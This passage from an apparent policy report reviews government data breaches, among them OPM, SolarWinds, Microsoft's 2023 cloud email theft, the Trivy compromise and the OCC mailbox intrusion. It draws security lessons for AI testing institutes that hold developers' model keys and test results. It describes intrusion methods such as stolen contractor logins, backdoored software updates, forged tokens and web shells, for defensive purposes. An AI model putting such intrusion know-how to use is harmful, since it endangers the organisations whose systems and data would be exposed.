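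The United States treated the theft as intelligence-gathering, and its policy is to respond to that with counterintelligence rather than prosecution. By contrast, it had charged five Chinese officers in 2014 with hacking American companies for commercial gain. The FBI did arrest a Chinese national in 2017 for supplying malware linked to the OPM breach, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, and Seymour resigned in February 2016. The first identity protection contract, for the 4.2 million people whose personnel records were stolen, cost $20 million, nearly three years of the agency's cybersecurity budget. A judge later approved a $63 million settlement with victims.

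By June 2016 OPM reported that it had introduced two-factor login for all users, hired a chief information security officer, restricted remote access to government-owned computers and installed software to stop sensitive data leaving without permission. Progress was uneven. Its Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal 2015 found up to 23 major systems without valid authorisation, more than before the breach, and GAO reported in 2018 that OPM had still not reset some old passwords.

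### How far the case applies to AI bodies

OPM had a security budget suited to a personnel office, but it kept files that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to get. CAISI, a small unit whose holdings are growing, could end up with the same mismatch. CAISI has a parent agency to rely on, but OPM also relied on another department, whose data centre stored its personnel records. X2 reached that data centre through OPM's network. An institute that uses a larger agency's computers needs to make sure that an intruder on its own network can't easily move to the larger agency's.

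An institute that hires outside firms runs the same risk as OPM, since a stolen contractor login could open its files. When an institute tests a model on the developer's servers, the institute is in KeyPoint's position, and a stolen institute login could expose the developer. X2 also infected a KeyPoint web server in June 2014, so the contractor was itself a target. A developer has good reason to ask a government tester for the controls KeyPoint's account lacked, starting with a hardware key for each login and a limit on what the account can reach.

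Stolen documents that look harmless can help hackers plan a later theft. OPM played down X1's theft of the manuals because they contained no personal data, but they described the systems from which X2 stole data a few months later. A report on how a developer's safeguards work, or how an institute's test servers connect, could likewise help a hacker who hasn't yet found anything worth stealing.

Other parts of the OPM case apply less well to AI bodies. OPM ran ageing systems that dozens of offices had built separately, and it kept decades of records because the government still needed them. A new institute can start with modern systems, though it inherits some of its parent organisation's network. It also holds far less data. It could keep a few hundred test reports on one isolated server and delete many of them after each test. OPM could do neither with 21.5 million people's files. But a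 small collection is also faster to steal. X2 spent weeks copying investigation files, while a thief could copy a few hundred reports in minutes.

Unlike a stolen fingerprint, a stolen method for getting round a model's safeguards loses most of its value once the developer fixes the weakness, so a quick warning is much more useful. After discovering X2, OPM took 50 days to tell the public about the theft of personnel records and 85 days to tell them about the background investigation records. A developer who wasn't warned for 85 days could release a model whose weaknesses a foreign government already knew.

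A stolen password alone is less likely to work against federal agencies now than it was in 2015. The committee's first recommendation in 2016 was to move towards zero trust, which most large agencies have still not finished doing. Large thefts still happen. In September 2026 the Pentagon disclosed a breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps military personnel records. Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026) reported that the breach affected nearly 2.8 million living people and 294,000 dead people, and that the data included Social Security numbers and job specialties. Kovacs (2026), in *Pentagon Personnel Agency Data Breach Impacts 3 Million People*, reported the same total. The Defense Department has a far larger security budget than OPM ever had, so money alone was evidently not enough to prevent a large breach.

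The OPM case is better evidence of how a breach unfolds than of how likely one is at CAISI. It is only one incident, and people remember it because it was so bad, so it can't establish how often agencies lose their secrets.

OPM also plans to collect health insurance claims for federal workers and their families and keep them for 30 years. Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM’s health records collection plan* that Senate Democrats warned this could expose these people to another breach. Meanwhile, the agency has cut its workforce by a third, and in July it offered staff in its healthcare and insurance division another chance to leave, according to Heckman (2026) in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*.

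## SolarWinds and other intrusions through vendor software

The second intruder at OPM got in with a contractor's login. In a supply-chain compromise, hackers instead get in through software that an agency buys, and the agency may install the intruder's code itself. The best-known case in the US government began at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many agencies used to monitor their networks.

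### How the SolarWinds attack worked

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dated the start of the break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019. By January 2022 GAO had moved it back to as early as January 2019, citing the company's chief executive. The hackers first added test code to Orion, presumably to see whether anyone would notice. In February 2020 they began hiding a back door in a file that went into ordinary Orion updates. According to FedScoop, customers who updated between March and June unknowingly installed the back door.

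The Congressional Research Service's *SolarWinds Attack* (2020) reports that the hidden code, Sunburst, lay dormant for a while to avoid detection. It then contacted a server the hackers controlled and fetched instructions to copy files, run commands or take control of the machine. The hackers disguised this activity as normal network traffic.

Nearly 18,000 customers received the altered update, but the hackers followed up on very few of them. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as known victims, roughly 0.6% of the recipients. Many of the companies made technology that hackers could use to break into more networks. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was among the first agencies to confirm a breach, which involved senior officials' email accounts. A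 later update to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied involvement.

Hackers with potential access to 18,000 organizations can't follow up on all of them, so they start where they expect to find the most. A testing institute that holds five developers' test results would probably be high on the list, even if it has only thirty staff.

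FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the attack; the government did not. The firm found an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and traced the problem to Orion. The affected agencies had been exposed for up to nine months. FireEye had also disclosed the theft of its own hacking tools, which are closely equivalent to an AI institute's collection of methods for defeating safeguards.

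Neuberger said the government had missed the hackers because they launched the attack from inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies can see little of private networks, and because federal agencies could not see enough of their own networks.

On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected SolarWinds Orion products and hunt for intruders. Removing Orion was not enough, because the hackers could have used it to create logins for other software. In mid-March 2021, the clean-up was still in the third week of a planned four.

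### Why following the rules did not stop it

The Congressional Research Service judged that existing federal programmes probably would not have prevented the attack. FISMA leaves security to the head of each agency, and other recent laws covered how agencies buy and deploy technology but not how they manage it afterwards.

The attack also exposed agencies that installed updates promptly, as they are supposed to. The update containing the back door came from SolarWinds through its normal channel, so a check of the file's origin would have passed. An agency that installed no Orion updates all year would have been safe from the back door.

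In 2020 GAO reviewed 23 agencies and found that none had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk. Better practices might have led agencies to ask SolarWinds how it protected the machines on which it built its software, but they probably would not have revealed a back door that SolarWinds itself had missed.

Limiting Orion's connections would have been more useful. Sunburst needed instructions from outside, so if the server could reach only the agency's own machines, the hackers could not easily have used the malicious code, even after the agency installed it. A testing institute could apply the same limit to its own monitoring tools with little effort.

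Afterwards, agencies struggled to establish what had happened. GAO found that they had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence, and that they were often slow to share information with one another. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reported that only nine agencies could confidently confirm or rule out the activity they were looking for, and that 19 did not classify SolarWinds as a "major incident". Two of those 19 said they had lost no systems or data, and 16 gave no explanation. A developer whose files were held by one of those agencies might never have learned for certain whether the hackers had accessed them.

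### Later intrusions through other suppliers

**Cloud email.** In May 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading government email in Microsoft's cloud without breaking into any agency's own network. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass, called a token, and sign it with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, dating from 2016, and could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open organisations' mailboxes too, which gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox in the service.

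The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. That year, after a cloud outage, it stopped replacing such keys by hand but had not yet automated the job. When the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

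The State Department noticed the theft because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi". Microsoft told the Commerce Department about its losses on 23 June, a week after State raised the alarm. A testing institute inside Commerce couldn't have kept these hackers out. Federal rules would not have helped, because the board found that those rules did not consistently require cloud companies to manage such keys soundly. But the institute could have spotted the theft if somebody had bought the logs and monitored them. The board noted that Microsoft had charged for these logs until recently, and wanted cloud companies to supply them free.

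In December 2024 hackers reached the Treasury Department through BeyondTrust, a company whose service let technicians fix staff computers remotely. The department told Congress in a letter that the hackers had used a stolen key to override the service's security, get into workstations and open unclassified documents. According to CyberScoop, BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December, confirmed it on 5 December and told the Treasury on 8 December.

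ITPro's *Chinese threat actors breached the US Treasury in ‘major incident’*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the targets included the Treasury's sanctions office and the Office of Financial Research. CNN reported in January 2025 that the hackers had also reached the office that reviews foreign investments, which holds companies' confidential filings. Fortune (2025) described the hackers as opportunists who took whatever was on the hard drives they could reach. They would have taken less if staff had kept sensitive files off their own machines. The same precaution would matter at the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for unpatched software flaws, which the Treasury now leads.

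**Software on an agency's own servers.** In July 2025 hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft's first patch did not fully fix the flaws, so even customers who installed it promptly were still exposed. The hackers also stole cryptographic keys that could let them return after a working patch was installed. Microsoft blamed groups based in China. The Energy Department confirmed that the attack had reached its nuclear weapons agency but described the impact as minimal, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud version. Two years earlier hackers had exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud, so neither arrangement is always safer. If CAISI moved to the Energy Department, its tests would be exposed to the same flaws in suppliers' software as other organizations' tests.

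**Security tools.** Hackers stole data from the European Commission in March 2026 through a compromised version of Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for flaws. According to CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), the Commission received this version through its normal update channels. On 19 March the hackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. That day they ran a program to search for more passwords and keys, and created a new key for an existing user to avoid notice.

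The Commission's security staff received alerts on 24 March, and the Commission shut off the stolen key the next day. By then the hackers had copied about 92 GB of compressed data, which a criminal group published on 28 March. The data included names, email addresses and some messages, and came from websites that the Commission hosts for 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. RAND's planning figure for a useful compressed copy of a one-terabyte model is 100 GB, so the hackers could have taken nearly a whole compressed frontier model if the account had held one.

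The Commission reported that its internal systems were unaffected, and the AI Office did not send its first formal requests to developers until August. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the security of developers' files. It happened six months after the deadline for adopting measures under the EU's newer security rules, which shows that those rules had not stopped this kind of intrusion. The reporting rules worked better, since the Commission told CERT-EU about the breach the day after the alerts, as the law requires.

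### The reforms and what they achieved

In March 2021 an official on the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) compared the government's plans for software with the letter grades that New York restaurants must display in their windows. Buyers would see how secure a product was, and vendors would compete on security. The government also planned to modernise agencies' defences, starting with the nine agencies that the SolarWinds hack had exposed, and to move towards zero trust.

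The main result for software was a form on which vendors had to sign a declaration, known as an attestation, that they followed secure development practices. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) dates the form's government-wide use to 2024. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

The White House budget office ended the mandatory scheme on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), the office's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and may require component lists in their contracts. They must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds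 Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) stresses that agency heads remain responsible for what runs on their networks.

The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the OMB memo to create more uncertainty for vendors, since each agency can now ask for something different. SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* calls it odd that the memo endorses resources created under the rules it cancels.

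There is little evidence on whether the form made software safer. It was mandatory across the government for less than two years, and hackers stole BeyondTrust's key during that time. An attestation also depends on what the vendor knows. SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith in 2020 while hackers were inside its network, though the duty to sign might have pushed it to protect its build machines earlier.

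Component lists have similar limits. Sunburst was inside SolarWinds' own code, so a list of Orion's components would have looked normal. A list also can't reveal a stolen signing key. Lists help more after an attack, because an agency that knows where it runs Trivy can find the affected machines in minutes. CERT-EU recommends such an inventory for the tools that build and test software.

Zero trust would probably be the most effective defense against these attacks, because it limits how far an intruder can move from the first machine they compromise. Progress has been slow, even at the nine agencies where the government promised in 2021 to start. The Commerce Department was one of them, and its plan still fell short of NIST's advice in November 2026.

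The end of the standard form lets a capable testing institute ask harder questions of its few most important suppliers. But this takes staff, and a unit of CAISI's size may have nobody to read the answers. A small buyer benefits more from a standard form that a bigger agency has already checked than from the freedom to design a better one.

### Which suppliers could reach a model

When an institute tests a model remotely, its test program usually proves its identity with a key, a long secret string that the developer issued. A thief could use a copied key like a stolen login, so the institute needs to know which suppliers could read the key.

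| Supplier | Could it reach the key? | A way to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Yes, if the tests run there | Encryption keys that only the institute holds |
| Email and login provider | Yes, if testers sign in to developers' sites through it | Hardware keys; no test reports by email |
| Open-source evaluation tool | Yes, because it sends the key with each request | A fixed version that staff have reviewed |
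| Gateway that connects to many models | Yes, perhaps for several developers at once | A separate machine and key for each developer |
| Other code packages | Yes, if they run inside the test program | Fewer packages; a delay before updates |
| Scanner and automated build system | Yes, if staff store the key there | No model keys in the build system |
| Remote-support company | Yes, while a tester is logged in | A separate computer for testing |
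| Contractor that writes questions | No, unless it also runs the tests | Its own login, with a short life |
| Document server | Only if somebody saved the key there | Deletion after each test |

Code packages are the easiest to overlook. A test program may load 150 of them, written by people the institute has never heard of, and each package can usually read whatever the program can read. If each had a 0.05% chance per year of carrying malicious code into the institute, the chance that at least one would do so is about 7% a year (the 150 and the 0.05% are invented). That is more than the 5% used earlier for a break-in at a whole agency.

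LiteLLM makes gateway software, which passes requests to models from many companies through a single interface. This is convenient for an institute that runs the same test on five models, but it can put five developers' keys in one place, so the gateway needs particular care. Hartman (2026), who tracked the campaign behind the Commission breach for the SANS Internet Storm Center, reports that LiteLLM had to pause its releases until the security firm Mandiant had finished an investigation.

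An institute can reduce what hackers could steal from its contractors by giving them only the access they need. A firm that only writes chemistry questions, as Scale AI did for CAISI's benchmark, doesn't need a model key, but a firm that runs tests does. In 2026, outsiders reached Claude Mythos through a vendor.

A developer can make a stolen key much less useful by accepting it only from the institute's own server and only on the days of the test. A hacker would then have to work through that server, which is slower and gives the institute and the developer more chances to notice. The Cyber Safety Review Board made a similar recommendation to cloud companies, which was to tie tokens to a particular session or request so that a copied token fails elsewhere. The institute's server should also connect only to the developer. If the Commission's build system had been able to reach only a few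 approved addresses, the malicious scanner would have had more trouble sending the key out.

Waiting a week before installing new versions is another easy precaution. Hartman's main report on the Trivy campaign was out by 25 March, six days after the hackers stole the Commission's key, so a customer who had waited would probably have heard the warning before installing. The delay would not have helped against Sunburst, which went unnoticed for months. It also leaves known flaws open for longer, and attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists. An institute could exempt urgent security fixes from the wait.

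Institutes can also supply software. Britain's AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source framework that many other organisations use to test models. If hackers altered Inspect at its source, they could get the access keys of those who installed it, possibly including developers' own safety teams. AISI would then be in SolarWinds' position, so the machines it uses to build Inspect may need as much protection as its test results.

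### When developers and testers share suppliers

Developers and governments share many suppliers, so one supplier's failure could expose both at once. But sharing a supplier can be safer for a file that both already hold.

Suppose any cloud host has a 3% chance a year of a breach that exposes all its customers (an invented figure), and an institute holds copies of reports from five developers. If they all use the same host, each report has a 3% chance a year of leaking through it. If all six use different hosts, a report can leak through its developer's host or the institute's, and the chance rises to 5.9%. The average number of developers exposed each year doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30. The chance that all five developers' reports leak in the same year is about 3% either way, because a breach of the institute's host exposes them all.

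The calculations leave out how hackers choose their targets. In the SolarWinds intrusion, they followed up on fewer than one customer in a hundred, and BeyondTrust told CyberScoop that its breach affected a "limited" number of customers. If a supplier's failure gives hackers access to thousands of organisations, they may choose the institute and ignore the developers, especially if the developers segment their networks well. The institute's copy then adds to the risk even though the institute and the developers share a supplier.

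Sharing a host carries a further risk if the developer and the institute also use the same tool to watch for intruders. Orion was monitoring software, so the hackers controlled the tool that customers used to watch their networks. A developer that watches the institute's account with a different product has an independent chance of catching a thief. It probably makes sense for the two sides to share a host but not a monitoring tool.

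When organisations share a supplier, one alert customer can help uncover an intrusion that affects the others. The State Department's report led Microsoft to 21 other affected organisations, and thousands of SolarWinds customers learned they were at risk after FireEye discovered the breach. A developer with a large security team could similarly detect an intrusion that also affects an institute without one.

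Some suppliers also develop AI models. Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to governments and have agreements that let CAISI test their models. If CAISI kept its results on Google's servers, a rival such as OpenAI might reasonably ask who could read them. Encrypting the results with keys that only CAISI holds would address most of that concern, but data must usually be decrypted while a program works on it.

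Microsoft's record also bears on whether developers guard secrets better than governments do. A government customer detected the 2023 theft, which Microsoft had missed. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the company's security culture "inadequate" and noted that Russian hackers had separately got into some of its corporate email accounts, source code and internal systems, an intrusion Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. The board was judging Microsoft's cloud business rather than the teams that build its AI models, but its review is one of the few independent inspections of a company that now gives CAISI unreleased models.

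Warnings pass slowly along a chain of suppliers. BeyondTrust warned the Treasury six days after first noticing something odd. If an institute needed another week to work out whose material was on the affected machines, nearly half of a 30-day testing window would pass before the developer heard anything. Developers could ask in their agreements to be told within a day of any supplier's warning, even if the institute doesn't yet know whether it has lost anything, so that they can cancel the institute's keys before investigating.

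## Breaches of regulators that held companies' confidential files

A hacked AI regulator or testing institute would mainly lose other people's secrets, whereas OPM's hackers wanted the government's own records and the SolarWinds breach opened whole networks at once. The closest precedents are therefore break-ins at bodies that held confidential files from the companies they supervised. The best-documented cases involve a stock market regulator, a medicines agency, a chemical security programme, a bank regulator and a data protection authority.

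### Stolen earnings at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises American stock markets, and companies send it their financial reports through an online system called EDGAR. Before filing, a company can send a test file to check that EDGAR will process it properly. Some companies put real, unpublished quarterly results in these test files.

The SEC (2019) alleged that in 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around the login checks on EDGAR, its filing system, and copied test files, which he passed to traders. Between May and October 2016, the traders allegedly used the files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, thousands of filings were stolen, so most of them were probably useless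 to the traders.

According to the SEC, Ieremenko had earlier hacked the newswire services that distribute company announcements. He then sought the same kind of information from another organization that held it. A thief seeking AI test results could switch targets in the same way.

SEC chairman Jay Clayton learned of a possible intrusion in August 2017 through an investigation by the agency's enforcement staff, according to testimony quoted by Law360. The last of the trades was about ten months old by then. In *Statement on Cybersecurity*, Piwowar (2017) wrote that he had only just heard of the break-in, though he was a commissioner when it happened. In a 2017 report, GAO made 15 new security recommendations to the SEC, which had not fully carried out 11 earlier ones.

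Hackers could also trade on CAISI's results for an unreleased Google or Microsoft model, since both companies are publicly listed. In the EDGAR case, companies that put dummy numbers in their test files lost nothing. A developer can take the same precaution by sending dummy documents when checking that an institute's upload system works.

### Leaked and edited vaccine files

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, disclosed that hackers had broken in. Pfizer and BioNTech said in a joint statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*, that the hackers had accessed documents from the application for their COVID-19 vaccine. The EMA traced the breach to a single IT application and notified the companies whose documents it knew the hackers had opened. It later confirmed that some of the stolen documents had appeared online.

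The leak included confidential emails from November about the evaluation of vaccines, and The Pharma Letter reported that the hackers had manipulated some of them. Nadkar, writing for Reuters, reported the EMA's explanation that the individual emails were authentic, but the hackers had picked messages from different users, combined screenshots from several mailboxes and added titles. The agency warned that this could undermine trust in vaccines.

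This was an unusual loss of integrity, because the hackers changed what the public saw of the EMA's records without needing to change the records themselves. Someone who stole CAISI's emails could do the same, for example by releasing the messages in which testers worried about a model and leaving out those in which they resolved the worry. CAISI could publish a digital fingerprint of each final report so that anyone could recognise an altered copy. That would not help against a misleading selection of real emails, and to rebut one, CAISI might have to release more of the developer's confidential material.

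The EMA kept working throughout. The EU authorised the Pfizer vaccine in late December and Moderna's in early January, both after the agency had disclosed the attack. Neither company could easily have held back its file, because the EU would not have authorised its vaccine without it.

### Two break-ins through Ivanti software

Ivanti is a software company whose products manage devices and remote connections. Flaws in them let hackers into two regulators, two years apart.

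The first was CISA, which ran a security programme for chemical plants. Plants had to submit surveys, vulnerability assessments and site security plans through an online portal, described in CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)*. Someone planning to steal chemicals or attack a plant would find these files very useful. They closely resemble the accounts of their own defences that AI developers have been asked to give the EU's AI Office.

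An intruder was active in the system from 23 to 26 January 2024. The intruder planted a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands, and used it several times over two days, according to a CISA advisory quoted by Security Affairs. CISA found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. But it could not rule out access to the plants' files, and it wrote to the companies on 20 June, 146 days after the intrusion ended (CISA, 2024). The Record had first reported the intrusion in March, according to its article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

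Congress had also let CISA's legal authority for the programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in. CISA may have kept the files in case Congress revived the programme, but in the meantime they put the plants at risk with little benefit to anyone.

The Dutch data protection authority had a smaller loss. On 29 January 2026 Ivanti told the Dutch national cybersecurity centre about flaws in its software for managing staff phones. Hackers had used the flaws to attack the authority and the council that runs the courts. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security informed parliament in a letter dated 5 February, *Incident bij de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens en de Raad voor de rechtspraak* (2026). Security Affairs' *Dutch agencies hit by Ivanti EPMM exploit exposing employee contact data* lists the names, work email addresses and phone numbers of the authority's staff among the data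 the hackers reached. The authority has confidential files from investigating companies, but the reported loss did not include them. This is the weakest precedent of the five, though a list of a regulator's staff would help a hacker write convincing emails to the companies it supervises.

### The bank regulator's mailboxes

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 American banks. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, that the banks send the OCC financial data, descriptions of their cybersecurity and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Some also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information and can reveal the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations.

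From about May 2023, an intruder read staff email at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which was stored in Microsoft's cloud. The intruder used a service account, a type meant for software rather than a person, that had administrator rights. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruder accessed roughly 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the OCC on 11 February 2025, about 21 months after the intrusion began. The OCC shut down the account the next day.

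The banks learned about it much more slowly. On 26 February the OCC announced the incident and said it had no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, 61 days after confirming the break-in, although its own rules give a bank 36 hours to report a serious computer incident. It was still working out what the emails contained. Some banks had learned from Bloomberg how serious the breach was.

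The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) records that the inspector general's audit for fiscal 2025 rated the agency's security programme level 4, which counts as effective. Microsoft found the intruder that same year. The auditors may have given credit for the repairs, but the grade is another reason not to treat a good audit as proof that there is no intruder.

In February 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in BankNet, the portal through which banks send the OCC files, and in related systems. The OCC fixed it the next day, suspended the systems and checked months of logs. It concluded that only the researcher had got in and that no data had left. Ten months earlier the OCC had asked the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike to examine BankNet, so either they missed the flaw or it appeared later. The OCC handled this incident much better than the email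 breach, partly because it had good logs.

| Body | Companies' files it held | Time the intruder had | What the intruder took | Harm shown | Companies' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2016 | Unpublished financial results | At least five months, judging by the trades | Thousands of filings | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits | Funds asked to delay new filings, and the SEC agreed |
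| EMA, 2020 | Vaccine applications | Unclear | Vaccine documents and emails | A misleading leak during a pandemic | Applications went ahead |
| CISA chemical tool, 2024 | Plants' vulnerabilities and security plans | Up to four days | No sign of copying | None shown | Little left to withhold, as the programme had lapsed |
| OCC, found 2025 | Banks' finances and security assessments | About 21 months | About 150,000 emails | None shown by mid-2025 | Several large banks paused electronic sharing |
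| Dutch data protection authority, 2026 | Case files on companies | Unclear | Staff contact details | None shown | None reported |

### How the hackers got in, and what was waiting for them

The intruders came in through a filing portal, a remote-access device, a phone-management system and cloud email, all of which had to be reachable from the internet. The EMA breach may be an exception, because the agency did not name the application involved. A regulator needs internet-facing systems so that companies can reach it, but it can keep very few files on them. An AI institute could move each report from its upload portal to an isolated computer within the hour, so that a hacker who broke into the portal would find only the most recent reports.

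Email is a poor place to store such files. Every message leaves copies with the sender and each recipient, and a senior supervisor's mailbox gathers material from many companies even if nobody decides to pool it. An AI testing institute can avoid this risk by never accepting test reports by email. Citigroup did not join the banks that cut back on sharing information after the OCC breach. A person familiar with the matter told Banking Dive that the bank had not usually emailed classified information. Citigroup was also under a consent order, a formal agreement to fix its failings, so it may have felt less free to hold back.

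Some of the stolen or exposed material was no longer needed, including an EDGAR test file whose test had finished and the chemical plants' files, which belonged to a lapsed programme. The privacy lawyer Lisa Sotto told Sagalow (2025) that the OCC should have moved some information to a more secure archive, but that this is very hard to do thoroughly when people work by email.

Deleting old files helps less against a hacker who stays for months, and the lengths of these break-ins give an idea of how much less. Suppose companies send files at a steady rate and a regulator keeps each one for five years. A hacker with two days' access could copy about five years' worth. If the regulator deleted files after 30 days, the same hacker would get 98% less. A hacker who stayed for 21 months would also copy everything that arrived in that time, so the 30-day rule would reduce the amount stolen by only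 73%, and the files it protected would mostly be old ones. Old reports on AI models that have since been replaced have little value, so deletion by an AI regulator would protect even less against a patient hacker.

Late detection was less consistent across the breaches. Outsiders alerted the OCC, and the SEC's chairman learned of its intrusion through a trading investigation. CISA, which specialises in cybersecurity, found and removed its intruder within days, but the chemical plants still waited nearly five months for a warning.

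### Did companies share less afterwards?

JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the OCC in April 2025, and Banking Dive reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Bank of America did too. In a 9 June letter to the Treasury secretary, published by SIFMA (2025), trade groups said banks were still reconnecting, so the pause lasted nearly eight weeks or longer for some banks. It is unclear when the last of them reconnected.

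OCC examiners, who work inside the large banks, could still inspect them and see the information there. In the terms used for AI testing, the banks ended the OCC's custody of their information but not its access.

The banks' decision to close the channels they used to send files to the OCC was also defensible. Regulators expect banks to manage the risk from every outside organisation that handles their data, and the banks applied their usual procedure to the OCC. The trade groups argued that a bank forced to reconnect too early might break its own risk policy. Some local examiners still expected banks to send sensitive files through the closed channels. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer, didn't think the banks' position was "crazy", since they owe confidentiality to others. David Weber, a former enforcement counsel at the OCC, called the banks' move "historic" and a sign that the agency's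 power to examine banks was breaking down.

The trade groups wanted to make part of the change permanent. They asked that banks be allowed to keep their most sensitive data, such as the results of simulated attacks, on their own systems, where officials could read it but not easily copy it. They also wanted warnings within 72 hours, the same security standards for regulators as for banks, and fewer, better coordinated examinations. Banks receive an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it. Cutting duplicate requests would reduce what hackers can steal, but the breach also gave banks a chance to bargain for fewer examinations, which they would want even if the OCC's security were perfect.

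In fiscal 2026 the OCC began aligning its internal security controls with the programme it uses to examine banks, which is close to what the trade groups had asked for. The breach may not have been the only cause of this change.

The investment fund industry was reluctant to give the SEC sensitive data even before the public knew of any breach there. The SEC had planned to collect detailed monthly data on funds' holdings, which traders could exploit. Dechert's *SEC Announces Delay in Form N-PORT Filing Requirements* (2017) reports that the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body, asked for a one-year delay on 20 July 2017 because it was worried about data security. The SEC disclosed the EDGAR intrusion two months later, and in December it postponed the filings by nine months. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Delays N-Port Filing Requirements, Requires Larger Funds to Maintain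 Data* (2017) quotes the SEC's explanation that staff needed time to make EDGAR able to process the data securely.

From June 2018 the larger funds had to keep Form N-PORT data in their own records instead of filing it, and they were still doing so in March 2019, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Modifies Form N-PORT Filing Timeline* (2019). Faegre Drinker told clients that the SEC then changed the filing timetable to make the non-public data it held less sensitive. The SEC itself chose to collect less data for a while, and the breach affected its data collection for longer than the OCC's breach is known to have affected banks.

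### Could AI developers do the same?

Banks are legally required to submit to examination, but some cut back on sharing information within days of learning how bad the breach was. Developers that work with CAISI or Britain's AISI have only voluntary agreements, so they could legally cut back at least as much. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and fine companies that refuse, so developers there would more likely copy the trade groups and offer officials a reading room.

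A complete withdrawal from CAISI would be politically risky for a developer, given how quickly the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models, so a partial one is more likely. A developer might insist that every test run on its own servers, which would do little harm to CAISI's work, or hold back its reduced-safeguard models, which would make the tests much less informative. It could also leave the most embarrassing page out of a report. CAISI often wouldn't notice, because only the developer knows what its internal tests found, whereas bank examiners have checklists that let them spot a missing document.

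Even a short pause would do more damage in AI than in banking. The OCC fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months, so an eight-week pause takes up about a tenth to a seventh of the cycle, and OCC examiners were still on site. In AI, an eight-week pause could cover the whole 30-day testing window, and the model would reach its first users without a government test.

One institute's breach could also affect others. After the OCC's breach, the trade groups demanded better security from all the financial regulators, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had not been breached, issued a statement about its own secure email system. A developer that heard of a theft at AISI would probably question CAISI about its security the same week, and might pause its arrangements with both institutes until it had answers.

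Regulators can take steps to keep such a pause short. The OCC commissioned outside reviews, shared independent assessments of some of its systems and held regular meetings, and the trade groups credited it for keeping in touch. An AI institute could agree with each developer in advance on which systems the developer could disconnect, what evidence it would accept before reconnecting, and how tests in progress would continue, for example on the developer's own servers. Otherwise the two sides would have to negotiate these terms during an investigation, with a release date approaching.

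### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The five cases look striking because the list leaves out the years in which regulators had no breach. Five known breaches in a decade is about what one would expect from ten regulators that each had a 5% yearly risk, or from a hundred that each had a 0.5% yearly risk. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how many regulators to count, which is unclear because the bodies differ so much in size and in what they hold. The cases therefore don't support the 5% figure used for illustration earlier, or any other figure.

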